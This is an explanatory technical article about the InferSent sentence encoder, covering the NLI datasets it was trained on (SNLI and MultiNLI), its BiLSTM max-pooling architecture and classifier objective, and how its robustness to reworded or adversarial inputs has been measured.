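# Sentence encoders trained on natural language inference and their robustness

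## Sentence vectors, inference data and the meaning of robustness

A sentence encoder is a neural network that turns a sentence of any length into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. Other programs can then use the vector in place of the words. For example, a classifier can use it to sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, and a search engine can find the stored sentence whose vector is nearest to the query's.

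In *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data*, Conneau, Kiela and colleagues (2017) presented an encoder now known as InferSent, which runs a recurrent network over a sentence in both directions and keeps the largest value for each dimension. They trained it on sentence pairs for natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and its vectors were useful well outside that task. *StaRSE* (2026) notes that the strongest sentence representations now come from contextual encoders, transformer networks that give a word a different vector in each sentence. But developers later trained transformer encoders on the same sentence pairs, and much of what researchers learned about InferSent's failures concerns the pairs as much as the network.

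### From words to sentences

Word vectors came before sentence vectors. GloVe, the set that InferSent uses, gives each word 300 numbers, computed from counts of which words occur near which others in a large body of text. Words that occur near similar words get similar vectors. These vectors are static, so "bank" has the same vector whether the text is about rivers or money. A word that was missing from the original text has no vector. Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *A New Pair of GloVes*, retrained GloVe on newer text partly because the 2014 set has no vectors for words such as "covid".

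The simplest way to get from words to a sentence is to average. If the words of a sentence have vectors $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the sentence vector is

$$s = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t .$$

Summing word vectors ignores word order, so "dog chased human" and "human chased dog" get identical vectors, an example from *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024). A plain average also gives too much weight to uninformative words.

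Averaging word vectors still works surprisingly well, presumably because many tasks depend mostly on which words are present. In *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation*, Wada, Hirakawa and colleagues (2025) took word vectors from a transformer, retuned them for averaging, and matched SimCSE, a basic transformer sentence encoder, on some data sets. So a test that ignores word order will not show whether an encoder that uses it is worth the extra computation.

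### One vector for many uses

By the mid-2010s, many networks could combine word vectors into sentence vectors, but developers usually trained each network on a single labelled task. Kiros, Zhu and colleagues (2015) objected in *Skip-Thought Vectors* that the resulting vectors suited only that task. They wanted to train an encoder once and reuse its sentence vectors across tasks, as people already did with word vectors.

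SkipThought, the encoder built by Kiros and colleagues, learns from the order of sentences in novels and needs no labelled data. Given three consecutive sentences, it encodes the middle one ("I could see the cat on the steps") as a vector, and a second network is trained to reproduce the neighbours ("I got back home" and "This was strange") from that vector. After training, Kiros and colleagues froze the encoder and tested it on eight tasks by fitting only small linear models on top of its vectors, a method that became standard.

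SkipThought was the encoder to beat in 2017. Conneau and colleagues describe its best version, which adds a technique called layer normalisation, as the product of 64 million sentences and a month of training. (The table in Kiros and colleagues counts 74,004,228 sentences in the same collection of books.)

Encoders trained on human-made pairings had mostly done worse than SkipThought. *Learning Distributed Representations of Sentences from Unlabelled Data* (Hill, Cho and Korhonen, 2016) compared encoders on six classification tasks, and SkipThought came first on three. On film reviews it reached 76.5% accuracy, compared with 64.7% for an encoder trained to translate English into French and 61.9% for the better of two encoders trained on image captions. The exception was a model that averaged words and was trained to match dictionary definitions to the words they define. It came first on two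 tasks, beating SkipThought by at most 0.2 points on each. The ranking changed when Hill and colleagues compared sentence vectors directly, by the angle between them. Shallow models that add up word vectors then generally did better than deep ones.

Conneau and colleagues suggest that supervised training does worse because a network picks up the biases of its training task and discards whatever else the sentence contained. Computer vision researchers had got past this problem. They routinely trained a network on ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs, and then reused its features for other tasks such as recognising faces. This suggested that supervised training could work for language too, but that researchers had not yet found the right dataset. Conneau and colleagues chose NLI because they thought it could not be done well without working out what both sentences mean.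 Trained on 570,000 labelled pairs in less than a day on one graphics processor, their encoder beat the released SkipThought vectors on eight of ten transfer tasks.

### The inference task and its two datasets

An NLI example has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and one of three labels. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) gave their workers instructions with an example for each label, all using the premise "Two dogs are running through a field."

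| Hypothesis | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| There are animals outdoors. | entailment | definitely true, given the premise |
| Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | neutral | might be true |
| The pets are sitting on a couch. | contradiction | definitely false |

The standard is what a person would conclude from the premise and ordinary knowledge of the world, which is looser than logical proof. The third label also depends on assuming that "the pets" are the two dogs. Similarly, "a boat sank in the Pacific" and "a boat sank in the Atlantic" contradict each other if there was one boat, but are neutral if there were two. Always assuming a single event does not solve the problem, because a sentence about a Supreme Court appointment would then contradict a sentence about somebody's lunch.

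Bowman and colleagues tied every pair in their dataset, SNLI, to one scene. The premises come from Flickr30k, a collection of about 160,000 captions for 30,000 photographs. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs, read a caption without seeing the photograph and wrote one new caption for each of the three labels. About 2,500 people produced 570,152 pairs. Other workers relabelled about a tenth of the pairs, giving each five judgements; at least three agreed in 98% of cases and all five in 58%. The method keeps the labels balanced, but it also leaves annotation artifacts, which are habits of wording that reveal the label.

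Captions cover a narrow slice of English. They are short and concrete, and words like "should" or "believe" hardly occur in them. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, built MultiNLI to widen the range, with 433,000 pairs by 387 annotators. The recipe is nearly the same, but the premises come from ten genres:

- face-to-face conversations and telephone calls
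- government documents, fundraising letters and the 9/11 Commission's report
- articles from the magazine *Slate*, travel guides, and non-fiction from Oxford University Press
- short pieces on linguistics for lay readers, and fiction

Only five of these ten genres appear in the training data. The test data is split into a "matched" half from those five genres and a "mismatched" half from the other five. Premises average 22.3 words, up from 14.1 in SNLI. Modal verbs such as "should" appear in 28% of development pairs, compared with under 1% in SNLI.

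MultiNLI is much harder than SNLI for a neural network. Williams and colleagues trained and tested a bidirectional recurrent encoder (BiLSTM) on each dataset separately, and its accuracy was 81.5% on SNLI and 66.9% on MultiNLI. Noisier labels cannot explain the gap, because individual annotators matched the majority label about equally often in both datasets (88.7% and 89.0%). Researchers often train on the two datasets together, a combination called AllNLI.

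### Encoding apart, comparing together

There are two ways to build a network for this task, and only one of them produces a sentence encoder. In the first, the same encoder $E$ processes each sentence alone, and a classifier $C$ receives just the two results:

$$u = E(\text{premise}), \qquad v = E(\text{hypothesis}), \qquad \text{label} = C(u, v).$$

In the second, the network compares the sentences word by word before it predicts a label. It can match "dogs" with "animals" and "field" with "outdoors", typically through attention, which weights the words of one sentence by their relevance to each word of the other.

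Cross-sentence comparison gets better scores. In tests by Williams and colleagues, a cross-sentence model called ESIM reached 86.7% on SNLI and 72.3% on matched MultiNLI, a little over five points above the BiLSTM encoder in each case. But ESIM's representation of a premise changes with the hypothesis, so it can't be stored and reused with other hypotheses. With separate encoding, $u$ depends on only one sentence. Comparing every pair among 10,000 sentences therefore takes 10,000 encoder runs and some fast arithmetic on the stored vectors, while a cross-sentence model has to run about 50 million times.

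Researchers who cared about representations accepted the lower scores. The RepEval 2017 competition on MultiNLI required a fixed-length vector for each sentence and banned attention between the two sentences in a pair. In *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task*, the organisers (Nangia, Williams and colleagues, 2017) argued that models with cross-sentence attention differ largely in how they align the sentences, so ranking them tells us little about how well each model represents a sentence.

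### Two senses of robustness

People use "robust" for two different properties of such a system, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the other.

A classifier is robust if it predicts the correct label after its input is changed. Suppose an input $x$ with correct label $y$ is changed to $x'$ with correct label $y'$. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) defines robust accuracy as the share of changed inputs for which the model $f$ gives the correct label, $f(x') = y'$. Most tests use changes that should not affect the label ($y' = y$), so a good model's prediction should stay the same. Others make a small edit that does change the label, so the prediction should change too.

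Vector robustness concerns $E$ alone: the sentence vector should move when the meaning does, and otherwise stay put. The usual measure of movement is drift, $1 - \cos(E(x), E(x'))$, which is zero when the two vectors point the same way. Low drift on its own is a poor goal. As *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) points out, an encoder that maps every text to the same vector never drifts and is useless. That paper asks for selective sensitivity instead. For a sentence $x$, list some edits that keep its meaning, $G_{\text{inv}}$, and some that change it, $G_{\text{sig}}$, and compute

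$$\Delta^2(x) = \min_{x' \in G_{\text{sig}}} \lVert E(x') - E(x)\rVert^2 \;-\; \max_{x' \in G_{\text{inv}}} \lVert E(x') - E(x)\rVert^2 .$$

A positive gap means that every change of meaning moves the vector further than any harmless rewording does. Averaged word vectors cannot have a positive gap if the edits include changing "the dog chased the cat" to "the cat chased the dog", since that edit does not move the vector. *SAGE* (2025), a benchmark for current embedding models, similarly checks whether texts with superficial changes stay closer to the original than texts with altered meaning.

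A stable label does not always require a stable vector. If the premise about the dogs becomes "Two cats are running through a field", "There are animals outdoors" still follows, so the label should stay the same, but the vector should move because the premise means something different. Most research has studied labels; *CDAE* (2026) observes that robustness work has concentrated on performance under attack and paid less attention to whether sentence representations stay stable under harmless rewording. In *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)*, Frank and Afli (2026) had people rate how faithfully rewritten texts kept their meaning, and measured how far one recent encoder's vectors moved on the same texts. For most kinds of rewriting, the correlation between ratings and movement was only about −0.20, so vectors often moved substantially even where raters saw no loss of meaning.

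### Three ways to test, and where the blame falls

A stress test applies a fixed rule to a whole dataset. *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2018), for example, adds "and false is not true" to the end of every hypothesis in MultiNLI's development data. The addition is always true, so no label should change. Every model is tested on the same sentences, so their scores are comparable. The choice of rules was less neutral, because Naik and colleagues derived them from one encoder's errors. They also call their examples adversarial, although they did not search for sentences that make a given model fail.

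Adversarial examples in the stricter sense come from a search, in which a program replaces words or characters until the model's answer changes. This gets closer to the worst case, but it produces a different test set for each model, and the replacements may also change the correct answer. Wang and colleagues cite a check of existing methods which found that a significant portion of the altered examples had not kept their labels.

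The remaining approach tests encoders on unaltered sentences from a different dataset. The BiLSTM that Williams and colleagues trained on MultiNLI scored 50.8% on SNLI, about 31 points below the same design trained on SNLI. Differences in labelling probably don't explain the gap, since the two sets of annotators worked from very similar instructions, as *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks* (2018) notes. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) treats adversarial examples found by search as a special case of such a shift, one that stays close to the original data. Unlike those examples, the shift between MultiNLI and SNLI was not designed to lower accuracy.

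Most of the early tests score the encoder and the classifier together, so a wrong label may mean either that the vector lost information or that the classifier misused information the vector kept. For example, when adding "and false is not true" changes the answer to contradiction, the encoder may have recorded the extra words correctly while the classifier had learned to associate "not" with contradiction.

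Sometimes we can tell whether a mistake arose in the sentence vector or in the classifier. All the models that Bowman and colleagues tested labelled "a man bit a dog" as entailed by a caption about a German shepherd biting a man. One of those models summed word vectors, which gives "a man bit a dog" and "a dog bit a man" the same vector, so no classifier could have labelled both correctly. Another was a recurrent network that processes words in order, so its label alone does not show where the mistake arose.

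Results on SICK, a smaller inference dataset, suggest that the classifier can affect accuracy a great deal. Bowman and colleagues trained a recurrent model on SNLI and applied it to SICK unchanged. It scored 46.7%, which they suspected was due to subtle differences in how the labelling task was presented to annotators. Conneau and colleagues later froze their SNLI-trained encoder, fitted a new classifier on SICK's training pairs, and got 86.3%. The encoders differ, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the second result shows that vectors learned from SNLI can hold most of the information needed for SICK.

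## From word vectors to one sentence vector: the BiLSTM with max pooling

The way an encoder builds a sentence vector affects how much of the sentence the vector can hold. In InferSent, training changes only the two recurrent networks, because the GloVe vectors stay fixed and max pooling has no weights.

### Looking up the words

Facebook's released code splits a sentence into words and punctuation marks, adds a marker at each end, and looks up a vector of 300 numbers for each item. Conneau and colleagues kept these vectors fixed during training, which probably lowered accuracy slightly. Nie and Bansal (2017), in *Shortcut-Stacked Sentence Encoders for Multi-Domain Inference*, let training adjust the word vectors in a similar encoder, and accuracy on MultiNLI's development data rose from 71.8% to 72.7% on the matched half and from 72.6% to 72.8% on the mismatched half. But fixed vectors have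 an advantage when the encoder is applied to other text, because a word that never occurs in the inference data keeps its original position relative to the words that do, so the encoder can still make some use of it.

The code deletes words that have no GloVe vector before the network runs and leaves no placeholder, so their neighbours become adjacent. For example, "covid cases rose" and "cases rose" get the same sentence vector because GloVe lacks "covid". Two sentences that differ only in an unknown surname also get the same vector. The worst case is probably a misspelt "not". If the misspelling has no vector, the sentence gets the same vector as its opposite, and no classifier can tell the two apart.

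A sentence containing only unknown words is reduced to its two markers, so all such sentences have the same vector. The code has a fallback that substitutes the end marker when nothing is left, but it never runs because the markers have their own vectors. A second released version uses fastText word vectors instead, with the same filter. TextAttack, a toolkit for generating adversarial examples, includes a copy of the code as one of its checks on whether an altered sentence has kept its meaning. If an attack turns a word into an unknown string, this check treats the word as deleted.

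### Two passes over the sentence

The recurrent networks are LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process a sentence one word at a time. After word $t$, an LSTM holds two vectors of 2,048 numbers each: a cell state $c_t$, which serves as its memory, and a hidden state $h_t$, which is its output. InferSent uses the LSTM module from the software library PyTorch. The documentation page for PyTorch's *LSTM* gives the update, which in slightly condensed notation is

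$$
\begin{aligned}
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)\\
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)\\
g_t &= \tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t-1} + b_g)\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)\\
c_t &= i_t \odot g_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1}\\
h_t &= \tanh(c_t) \odot o_t.
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $x_t$ is the word's GloVe vector, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors element by element, and $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The forget gate $f_t$ sets what fraction of each old memory value is kept. The vector $g_t$ holds candidate new content, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of it enters the memory, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the memory goes into the output. When a forget value is near 1 and the matching input value is near 0, the old memory value passes almost unchanged to the next word, so information from early in a sentence can reach the end. Every number in $h_t$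 lies between −1 and 1.

A second LSTM, with its own weights, starts at the last word and works towards the first. At each word the encoder joins the two hidden states end to end:

$$h_t = [\overrightarrow{h}_t, \overleftarrow{h}_t],$$

which makes 4,096 numbers per word. In "the dog chased the cat", the forward half at "chased" depends on "the dog chased", and the backward half depends on "cat the chased".

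The equations also give the size of the network. Each of the first four lines needs a matrix of 2,048 × 300 weights for the word vector and another of 2,048 × 2,048 for the previous hidden state. With four lines and two directions, that makes

$$2 \times 4 \times 2{,}048 \times (300 + 2{,}048) = 38{,}469{,}632$$

weights, about 87% of them in the matrices that multiply the previous hidden state. PyTorch stores each bias $b$ as the sum of two vectors, which adds 32,768 numbers. At four bytes per number the total comes to about 147 megabytes (counting 1,048,576 bytes to the megabyte), and the documentation for *InferSent* lists a model file of that size. The word vectors are a separate download.

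### Taking the maximum

A sentence of $T$ words now has $T$ vectors of 4,096 numbers. Max pooling reduces them to one by taking, for each dimension $i$,

$$s_i = \max_{1 \le t \le T} h_{t,i}.$$

Mean pooling averages over the words instead. To see how this differs from max pooling, suppose a toy encoder with four dimensions produces the following hidden states for "dogs chase cats".

| | Dim. 1 | Dim. 2 | Dim. 3 | Dim. 4 |
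|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dogs" | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| "chase" | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| "cats" | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| **Maximum** | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| **Mean** | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Now replace "cats" with "birds", whose state is (0.5, −0.3, 0.3, 0.1), and for the moment leave the other two rows alone.

| After the change | Dim. 1 | Dim. 2 | Dim. 3 | Dim. 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
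| **Maximum** | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **Mean** | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The mean moves in all four dimensions, by a third of the difference between the two words. The maximum moves only in dimension 3, where "cats" had supplied it, by the full 0.3. A dimension of the max-pooled vector changes only if the old word supplied the maximum or the new word exceeds it. For example, if "birds" had 0.8 in dimension 1, the maximum there would rise to 0.8. Max pooling therefore concentrates the change in fewer dimensions, but it doesn't necessarily make the vector steadier. The total distance moved in this example is similar, 0.30 for the maximum and 0.26 for the mean.

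In the real encoder the other rows change too. Suppose dimensions 1 and 2 come from the forward LSTM and dimensions 3 and 4 from the backward one. The forward LSTM processes "dogs" and "chase" before it reaches the last word, so their first two values stay the same. The backward LSTM starts from the last word, so their last two values can change. If the fourth value for "dogs" drops from 0.3 to 0.1, the maximum in dimension 4 drops to 0.2, even though neither "cats" nor "birds" ever supplied it. Changing any word affects the forward half of the states from that word onwards and the backward half of the states up to and including that word, so at least half of every word's state can change.

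The same recurrence lets the encoder distinguish "dogs chase cats" from "cats chase dogs". Max pooling ignores order, so all information about word order must come from the hidden states.

If the existing states stayed fixed, adding words could only raise a maximum, but it would dilute a mean. Maini, Kolluru and colleagues (2020), in *Why and when should you pool?*, tested this by adding random Wikipedia sentences to film reviews at test time. Accuracy fell a lot with mean pooling, but much less with max pooling or attention. A BiLSTM without pooling lost the most accuracy when the Wikipedia text was on both sides of the review, because its sentence vector uses only the final state in each direction.

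Maini and colleagues also found that pooling helps a network learn from words in the middle of a text. In training, an error signal called the gradient travels backwards from the sentence vector to the hidden states and determines how the weights change. Without pooling, it passes through every recurrent step between the end of the text and a given word, and shrinks along the way. After training on 500 reviews, the gradient at the middle words had fallen to about one millionth. With max pooling, each dimension has a direct path to the state that supplied its maximum, and the gradient was almost the same size throughout the text.

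This explains the benefit of pooling better than the benefit of taking the maximum. With 1,000 training reviews, max and mean pooling performed about equally (78.0% and 78.4%), both far above the unpooled network. Max pooling led only with 5,000 reviews, by 84.7% to 82.6%. The reviews averaged about 240 words, and SNLI's captions are far shorter, so a shrinking gradient should be less of a problem on SNLI.

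### Seven encoders on the same data

Conneau and colleagues chose this design after training seven encoders on SNLI and comparing their accuracy on SNLI and on other tasks. The transfer score below is a "micro" average of development accuracy across those other tasks, weighted by the number of development examples in each.

| Encoder | How it forms the sentence vector | Size | SNLI test | Transfer |
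|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | last hidden state | 2,048 | 80.7 | 79.5 |
| GRU | last hidden state | 4,096 | 81.8 | 81.7 |
| BiGRU-last | last state in each direction | 4,096 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| BiLSTM-mean | mean over words | 4,096 | 78.2 | 83.1 |
| Inner attention | four weighted averages over words | 4,096 | 82.5 | 82.1 |
| Hierarchical ConvNet | maxima from four convolutional layers | 4,096 | 83.4 | 82.0 |
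| BiLSTM-max | maximum over words | 4,096 | 84.5 | 85.2 |

A GRU is similar to an LSTM but simpler, and a convolutional layer computes features from short runs of neighbouring words. BiGRU-last has the same architecture as SkipThought.

BiLSTM-max differs from BiLSTM-mean only in its pooling, and it scores 6.3 points higher on SNLI and 2.1 points higher on transfer. Nangia and colleagues report that one team in the RepEval 2017 competition gained over 2.5 points on both halves of MultiNLI's development data by switching from mean to max pooling. Another team found no substantial difference, possibly because its network applied attention within each sentence after pooling.

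A higher SNLI score does not always mean better transfer. Inner attention scores 4.3 points higher than BiLSTM-mean on SNLI but 1.0 point lower on transfer. Conneau and colleagues suspect that it over-specialises and loses general information, the problem they also blamed for the weakness of earlier supervised encoders. Unlike mean pooling, which weights every position equally, inner attention can put nearly all its weight on the parts of a sentence that matter for SNLI, and another task may need the rest.

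BiLSTM-max does not fit this explanation well, because max pooling is also selective, yet the model leads on both measures. It may do better because max pooling selects separately in each of 4,096 dimensions, so many words can contribute, whereas each of the four attention averages gives a word a single weight for all its dimensions. Conneau and colleagues did not test this.

I would also be careful about differences of around a point in the transfer column.

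*SUFISENT* (Brahma, 2018) extended BiLSTM-max with extra encodings. For "dogs chase cats", the forward LSTM already encodes "dogs", "dogs chase" and the whole sentence, and Brahma's encoder also includes "chase cats" and "cats" when it takes the maximum. With the same vector size and training data, its best version scored 86.6 on the micro average, 1.4 points above BiLSTM-max. But on the test sets of the same eight tasks, its unweighted average was only 0.1 points higher than InferSent's. The gap between inner attention and BiLSTM-mean is smaller than the 1.4-point lead that nearly disappeared in this second comparison.

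The recurrent networks may matter less for transfer than the table suggests. Kiros and Chan removed them from InferSent in *InferLite*. A version that ignored context and word order was still competitive on most transfer tasks, and adding convolutions over neighbouring words closed most of the remaining gaps.

The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also affected transfer. Conneau and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a learning rate of 0.1. They divided the rate by five whenever development accuracy fell, and stopped training once the rate was below 0.00001. Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, needed five passes through SNLI instead of ten, but its vectors did worse on the transfer tasks. They again attributed this to over-specialisation, but gave no figures for the drop in transfer performance.

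### The effect of vector size

Transfer scores rose with vector size for almost all seven encoders, particularly for BiLSTM-max, inner attention and the convolutional network. SNLI accuracy hardly changed. Conneau and colleagues suggest that larger vectors can hold information that is irrelevant to inference but useful for other tasks. They also point out that a linear classifier can separate classes more easily in more dimensions. This could raise scores even if the encoder captures no more of the meaning.

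Simple averages of word vectors also improve with size. In *Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Sentence Embeddings*, Eger, Rücklé and Gurevych (2019) trained and averaged word vectors of increasing size, and the transfer scores kept rising. At equal size, the then-popular encoders USE and Sent2Vec had little or no advantage over the averages. *Concatenated Power Mean Word Embeddings as Universal Cross-Lingual Sentence Representations* (2018) found that scores grew roughly logarithmically with vector size when several sets of word vectors were joined. Its method came very close to InferSent's overall result with a smaller vector and no recurrent network.

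Larger sentence vectors seem to help mainly when a test trains a classifier on them. In *ParaNMT-50M* (2017), they improved results on classification tasks but not the correlation with human ratings of sentence similarity, which is measured by comparing the vectors directly.

InferSent's lead over a 300-dimensional GloVe average probably comes partly from its larger vectors, which have 4,096 dimensions. But size cannot explain its lead over SkipThought, whose vectors have 4,800 dimensions, or the gap between max and mean pooling in the table.

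### Which words supply the maxima

Each number in the sentence vector comes from one position in the sentence, so it is easy to count how many each position supplies. The released code includes a function that plots these counts as a bar chart. Conneau and colleagues compared the charts for an untrained encoder and a trained one on two pairs of sentences. Before training, the maxima were spread fairly evenly, with somewhat more at the first and last positions. After training, they concentrated on the words that carry most of the meaning, although the network has no attention mechanism.

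These charts are illustrations, and it is easy to read too much into them. The state at "chase" also reflects the words around it, so a tall bar does not mean that "chase" alone produced those values. Each maximum also counts the same whether it is barely or far above the next-highest value.

If the pattern holds generally, whether it helps robustness depends on the word. A word that supplies few maxima can change without moving the sentence vector much, unless the change also alters its neighbours' states. This is desirable for "the" but harmful for "not", which can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

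### Stacking more layers

Several BiLSTMs can also be stacked. In Nie and Bansal's three-layer encoder, each layer receives the original word vectors and the outputs of all the layers below it, and max pooling applies only to the top layer. The encoder scored 86.1% on SNLI, 1.6 points above the published InferSent figure, but their own version of the single-layer encoder was already 0.7 points above that figure. On MultiNLI, the improvement over the single-layer version was larger, from 71.7% to 74.6% on the matched test data and from 71.2% to 73.6% on the mismatched data.

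On matched development data, three layers without the extra connections scored 72.6%, slightly below the 73.0% of one layer with 2,048 units. Giving each layer access to the word vectors raised the three-layer score to 74.2%, and adding the connections between layers made almost no further difference. By the same calculation as before, the three layers have about 111 million weights, nearly three times as many as InferSent.

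Talman, Yli-Jyrä and Tiedemann (2018), in *Sentence Embeddings in NLI with Iterative Refinement Encoders*, also had each layer process the word vectors again. They used three BiLSTMs, each after the first starting from the final states of the one before, and concatenated the max-pooled outputs of all three into the sentence vector. This design scored 86.6% on SNLI, while an ordinary stack and three unconnected BiLSTMs each scored 86.3%. The 95% confidence intervals, computed from samples of 1,000 pairs, overlap almost completely. Even the full 10,000 test pairs would leave a margin of about 0.7 points either way, more than the difference between the designs.

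The transfer results are hard to separate from the size of the sentence vector. Talman and colleagues' model beat InferSent on seven of ten tasks with 1,200 units per direction, which gives a vector of 7,200 numbers. With 600 units per direction, the vector has 3,600 numbers, slightly fewer than InferSent's, and the model was ahead on only three tasks. Talman and colleagues trained with Adam, so using Adam does not rule out good transfer, at least with a larger vector.

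The extra layers did not help with small changes of wording either. On Breaking NLI, a test set whose hypotheses differ from an SNLI premise by at most one word, Talman and colleagues got 65.1% with their encoder and 65.6% with InferSent.

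## The training objective: classifying pairs of sentence vectors

InferSent's encoder gets its training signal from a classifier that takes two sentence vectors and predicts the inference label. The encoder has no target vectors of its own because nobody can say what the right 4,096 numbers for a sentence are. It learns whatever makes the classifier's prediction easier, so the classifier's design affects what information the vectors contain.

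### From two vectors to a loss

One encoder, with one set of weights, turns the premise into $u$ and the hypothesis into $v$. Conneau and colleagues then join four pieces into a single list of matching features:

$$m = [\,u,\; v,\; |u-v|,\; u*v\,].$$

The third piece is the absolute difference in each dimension and the fourth is the product in each dimension. With 4,096 numbers per piece, $m$ has 16,384 entries. The classifier passes them through a hidden layer of 512 units and produces three scores $z_k$, one per label. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label $y$:

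$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad L = -\log p_y .$$

Hidden layers normally apply a non-linear function, but InferSent's does not, as Sileo, Van De Cruys and colleagues (2019) point out in *Composition of Sentence Embeddings*. Linear layers in a row are equivalent to one linear layer, so each score is just a weighted sum of the features:

$$z_k = a_k\cdot u + b_k\cdot v + c_k\cdot|u-v| + d_k\cdot(u*v) + \beta_k .$$

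Sileo and colleagues cite evidence that a more powerful classifier makes the sentence vectors worse. They suggest that such a classifier can predict accurately even from badly organised vectors. A linear classifier forces the encoder to organise information so that a linear model can use it, and most transfer tests fit a linear model to the vectors.

For a small example, suppose a toy encoder with two dimensions gives $u = (0.8, 0.1)$ for "Two dogs are running through a field" and $v = (0.5, 0.6)$ for "There are animals outdoors". Then $|u-v| = (0.3, 0.5)$ and $u*v = (0.40, 0.06)$. Suppose also that the classifier has learned these scores:

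$$
\begin{aligned}
z_{\text{entailment}} &= 2v_2 - 2u_2 + u_1v_1\\
z_{\text{neutral}} &= |u_1-v_1| + |u_2-v_2|\\
z_{\text{contradiction}} &= 2|u_1-v_1| - u_1v_1.
\end{aligned}
$$

| Label | Score | Probability | Score, sentences swapped | Probability, sentences swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 1.4 | 0.54 | −0.6 | 0.14 |
| Neutral | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.56 |
| Contradiction | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.31 |

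The correct label is entailment, so the loss is $-\log 0.54$, or about 0.62.

### The direction of entailment

Dogs running through a field entail animals outdoors, but not the other way round. Two of the four pieces can't register this, because $|u-v| = |v-u|$ and $u*v = v*u$. In the table, swapping the sentences changes only the entailment score, the only one that uses $u_2$ and $v_2$ separately. For any weights, the effect of a swap is

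$$z_k(u,v) - z_k(v,u) = (a_k - b_k)\cdot(u - v).$$

The right-hand side is the difference between two numbers, each computed from one sentence alone. The classifier can therefore place every sentence on a scale, perhaps from specific to general, and prefer entailment when the hypothesis is the more general of two similar sentences. This is probably a good rule for captions. It is less natural for an example from Sileo and colleagues, in which "It just rained" entails "The ground is wet" but not the reverse. To classify both directions correctly, the encoder has to put rain and wet ground in the correct order on the same scale it uses for dogs and animals.

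A drawback of the term $b_k \cdot v$ is that it scores the hypothesis without reference to the premise, so the classifier can use wording in the hypothesis that correlates with the label.

Sileo and colleagues tried features that depend on the order of the two sentences. One version replaced $|u-v|$ with $|v-u+t|$, where $t$ is a learned shift, and others multiplied different dimensions of the two vectors together. Averaged over six runs on AllNLI, the shift raised inference accuracy from 84.2% to 84.8%, but the transfer average rose only from 79.1 to 79.2. When they also gave the transfer classifier richer features, the average over three sentence-pair tasks rose from 69.8 to 70.4 for their preferred version. The symmetry seems to lower scores only slightly on these tests, though the tests may contain few pairs for which order matters.

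The choice of features mattered more in an earlier experiment by Mou, Men and colleagues (2015). *Natural Language Inference by Tree-Based Convolution and Heuristic Matching* used a different encoder and the signed difference $u-v$ instead of the absolute difference. The model's SNLI test accuracy depended on the features as follows.

| Features | SNLI test accuracy |
|---|---|
| $u*v$ | 72.5 |
| $u-v$ | 79.3 |
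| $u, v$ | 79.3 |
| $u, v, u*v$ | 80.7 |
| $u, v, u-v$ | 81.6 |
| $u, v, u-v, u*v$ | 82.1 |

Including $u-v$ as a feature alongside $u$ and $v$ added 2.3 points on the test data and 0.9 on the development data, even though a linear layer can already compute it by giving $u$ and $v$ opposite weights. Mou and colleagues conclude that the extra feature makes a good solution easier to find. By contrast, no weighted sum of $u$ and $v$ can reproduce the absolute difference that InferSent uses.

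### How the error reaches the encoder

For the premise vector, the gradient of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u} = \sum_k (p_k - y_k)\,\bigl(a_k + c_k * \operatorname{sign}(u-v) + d_k * v\bigr),$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. The expression for $v$ is similar, with $b_k$ in place of $a_k$, $u$ in place of the last $v$, and the opposite sign on the middle term.

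A training step can move the vectors of an entailed pair closer together in one dimension and further apart in another. In the toy example, the gradient in dimension 1 is 0.31 for $u$ and −1.12 for $v$. The step moves against the gradient, so it lowers $u_1$ from 0.8 and raises $v_1$ from 0.5, which brings the two values closer together. In dimension 2 the gradients are 0.62 and −0.62, so the step lowers $u_2$ from 0.1 and raises $v_2$ from 0.6. This moves the values further apart, because this classifier uses dimension 2 to detect the direction of entailment.

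The gradient continues from $u$ and $v$ back through the max pooling and the recurrent network. Both sentences pass through the same network, so their contributions to the gradient of its weights add up.

These features may also explain why the angle between two InferSent vectors reflects how similar the sentences are. On STS14, a set of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings, the cosine between SNLI-trained vectors correlated at 0.68 with the ratings, compared with 0.44 for the best version of SkipThought. Conneau and colleagues suspect that the difference and product features bring a notion of distance into training. The entries of $u*v$ add up to the dot product of the two vectors, and the cosine is that dot product divided by the product of their lengths. But the connection is loose, because the classifier can weight each dimension differently, while the cosine weights them all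 equally.

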